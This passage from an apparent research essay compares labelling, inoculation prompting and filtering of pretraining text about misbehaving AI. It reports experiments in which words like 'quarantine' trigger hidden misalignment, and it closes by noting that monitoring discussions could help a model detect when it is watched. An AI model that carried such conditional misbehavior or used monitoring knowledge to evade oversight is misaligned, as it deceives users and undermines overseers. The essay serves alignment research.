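Inoculation prompting and MeCo both put an explanation before the training text and later remove it, but for opposite reasons. Gao and colleagues use MeCo so that what the model learns with labels carries over to plain prompts, while Tan and colleagues use inoculation prompting to keep a trait from carrying over. A label for stories about misbehaving AI would have to let the facts carry over but not the conduct. The Spanish experiment gives some hope that this is possible, because the use of capital letters carried over and the use of Spanish did not.

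A cooldown on the same kind of stories without labels could undo the benefit. Inoculation prompting involves no further training after the prompt is removed, but in a cooldown the model would have to predict the same misconduct without a label to explain it. In the example above, the push toward the harmful token would return to 0.95, and the model would learn that AIs in unlabelled stories misbehave too. In the experiment with two languages, the model's default followed the half of the training data without the instruction.

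The choice of cooldown text should shift the model's default behavior, so the developer would need to leave out stories of misbehaving AI during the cooldown and could add accounts of AI behaving well.

Finishing training on clean data may hide misbehavior without removing it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, finetuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on harmless conversations. As the amount of harmless data grew, the model did better on standard tests, but a system prompt about coding still brought out the misbehavior. Some of this is the intended effect of a labelling scheme, which is supposed to limit the behavior to contexts where its label appears. But the cue here was an ordinary feature of the training data that a user could include by accident.

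Inoculation can also follow pretraining on good examples. Tice and colleagues found that pretraining on their documents did not by itself prevent emergent misalignment. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* applied inoculation prompts to two models pretrained this way, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and found no measurable interference between the methods.

### A label learned before finetuning

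The closest test of the proposal is *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, September 2026). The researchers added a token for a "quarantine" mode to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter model. They trained the model on 300 million tokens of documents about this mode, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text. In the documents, AIs in quarantine mode give dangerous advice, deceive people or help with crimes, and a commentary explains that they behave well outside the mode.

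The model was then trained to chat on 200,000 conversations that never mentioned the mode. Afterwards, it gave no dangerous advice in the tests, and its rate of other misbehavior was 2%. So the model rarely misbehaved by default, even though it had trained on a large amount of text about misbehaving AI tied to a marked context. However, no run used the same documents without the marker token, so the token may not be the reason.

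In the last stage, O'Brien and colleagues finetuned the model on 18,447 examples of harmful financial, medical and sports advice, with a system prompt that placed it in quarantine mode. The table gives the rates of misbehavior afterwards, as percentages. None of the test prompts contained the special token.

| Model | Mode named in the test prompt | Dangerous advice | Other misbehavior |
|---|---|---|---|
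| No quarantine documents | None | 49 | 41 |
| Quarantine documents | None | 21 | 17 |
| Quarantine documents | "sandbox" | 38 | 27 |
| Quarantine documents | "simulation" | 43 | 33 |
| Quarantine documents | "quarantine" | 51 | 37 |

The documents cut both rates by more than half, even though both models were finetuned with the same system prompts. Harmless habits in the same data, such as answering in German, still carried over to default behavior. But the ordinary word "quarantine" triggered about as much misbehavior as in the model that wasn't trained on the documents. A new token was meant to avoid such overlaps with everyday language.

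Some of the protection seems to come from having any special context at all, regardless of the documents' content. In other versions of the documents, the quarantine mode made an AI talk about baking or the Golden Gate Bridge, or changed nothing. These versions still reduced dangerous advice by about 9 points and other misbehavior by about 13.

More documents did not always help. In a separate set of runs, the rate of dangerous advice was lowest, 26%, at 300 million tokens and rose to 38% at 1.8 billion tokens. O'Brien and colleagues suggest the cause is negation neglect, which also undermined warnings on false documents. With enough examples, the misconduct may influence the model more than the statement that it belongs to one mode. The same recipe did not work consistently at 30 billion parameters and had mixed results at 550 billion.

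Ordinary inoculation prompting, which needs no midtraining, did better than midtraining on quarantine documents against dangerous advice and about equally well against other misbehavior. The results were more favorable to midtraining in one set of reinforcement learning runs, where only the model trained on the broadest mix of quarantine documents kept misbehavior near zero with every random seed. When the training also rewarded following precise formatting instructions, inoculation prompting again did better.

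This experiment differs from the proposal in two ways. First, the documents describe a label and its meaning, while MeCo would put a label in front of existing web text. Second, the token marks bad behavior that the model learns in finetuning, with no unlabelled cooldown afterward.

### Labelling or filtering

The obvious alternative to labelling text about AI is to filter it out, which seems to reduce a model's general knowledge only slightly. Tice and colleagues used a blocklist that removed about 9% of the pretraining text, and the filtered model scored the same as the unfiltered one on MMLU and one point lower on the average of seven benchmarks. None of those benchmarks tests knowledge of AI risks, which labelling would preserve and which a model needs to help with safety research.

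Broader filters can do more damage. For *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and measured how often they complied with harmful requests after finetuning on math. Training on only the safest web text raised this rate from 38.8% to 43.8%. Adding harmful text rewritten to explain its risks lowered it to 33.6%. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model trained only on safe text scored 6.0% on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, compared with 12.7% for one trained with rewritten harmful material from the start. Scores on most other benchmarks barely changed. These studies concern harmful requests, so they do not contradict the finding that removing text about AI slightly improved conduct. But they suggest that a model can handle a subject badly because it has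 never read about it.

Maini and colleagues also inserted harmfulness tags into unsafe pretraining text and steered generation away from the tags. This kept compliance near 8% after the math finetuning, compared with about 30% when they introduced the tags only after pretraining.

Labelling and filtering both start with a classifier that finds the relevant text, so neither takes much less work to prepare. Web addresses could not replace the classifier, because a single site may publish stories about all kinds of AI. Filtering also removes training data, and Tice and colleagues had to repeat documents to replace about 50 billion tokens. Applying the same blocklist only to a cooldown covering 10% of training would remove about 5 billion tokens.

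Classifier errors affect filtering and labelling differently. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 documents in 10,000 show an AI misbehaving, and the classifier flags 90 of them along with 400 harmless ones. Filtering removes the 400 harmless documents, while labelling keeps them, but only about 18% of the labelled documents then show misconduct, so the label explains it less well. Under either method, the ten documents the classifier missed stay in the training data without a label. A sensible compromise would be to define the labels strictly and filter the cooldown data much more broadly, since there is plenty of text to choose from for the cooldown.

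The main argument for filtering over labelling is that labelled behavior can leak. A model cannot imitate a story it has never read, but it can still learn deceit from stories about people, and the filtered model made bad choices 31% of the time. With labels, the misconduct stays in the model, and the quarantine results show how easily a related word can trigger it. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Don't Inoculate Everything* traces similar leaks in inoculation prompting to the use of one prompt on every example, which gives the model no examples of where the behavior should stop. A pretraining corpus with both labelled and plain text about AI would provide examples of both cases. A user could also supply the unwanted label on purpose, and *Sealing Conditional Misalignment in Inoculation Prompting with Consistency Training* notes that repeating an inoculation prompt can bring back the broader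 misbehavior.

A direct comparison is feasible because Tice and colleagues have released their documents and models and put the cost of a full run at about $35,000. One run would label the stories of misbehaving AI, a second would include them without labels, and a third would leave them out. The first two would each need two versions of the last part of training, one with such stories in plain text and one without. If the labelled and unlabelled runs behaved equally well after the version without stories, the choice of late text would explain the good behaviour and the labels would be unnecessary. The tests would have to include questions about the contents of the stories and prompts with words similar to the label, and the models would also have to be tested after ordinary post-training.

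Some text may be better left out of the training data whatever the result. Tice and colleagues give the example of detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model work out when someone is watching. A label might change how the model uses that knowledge by default, but the model would still have it.
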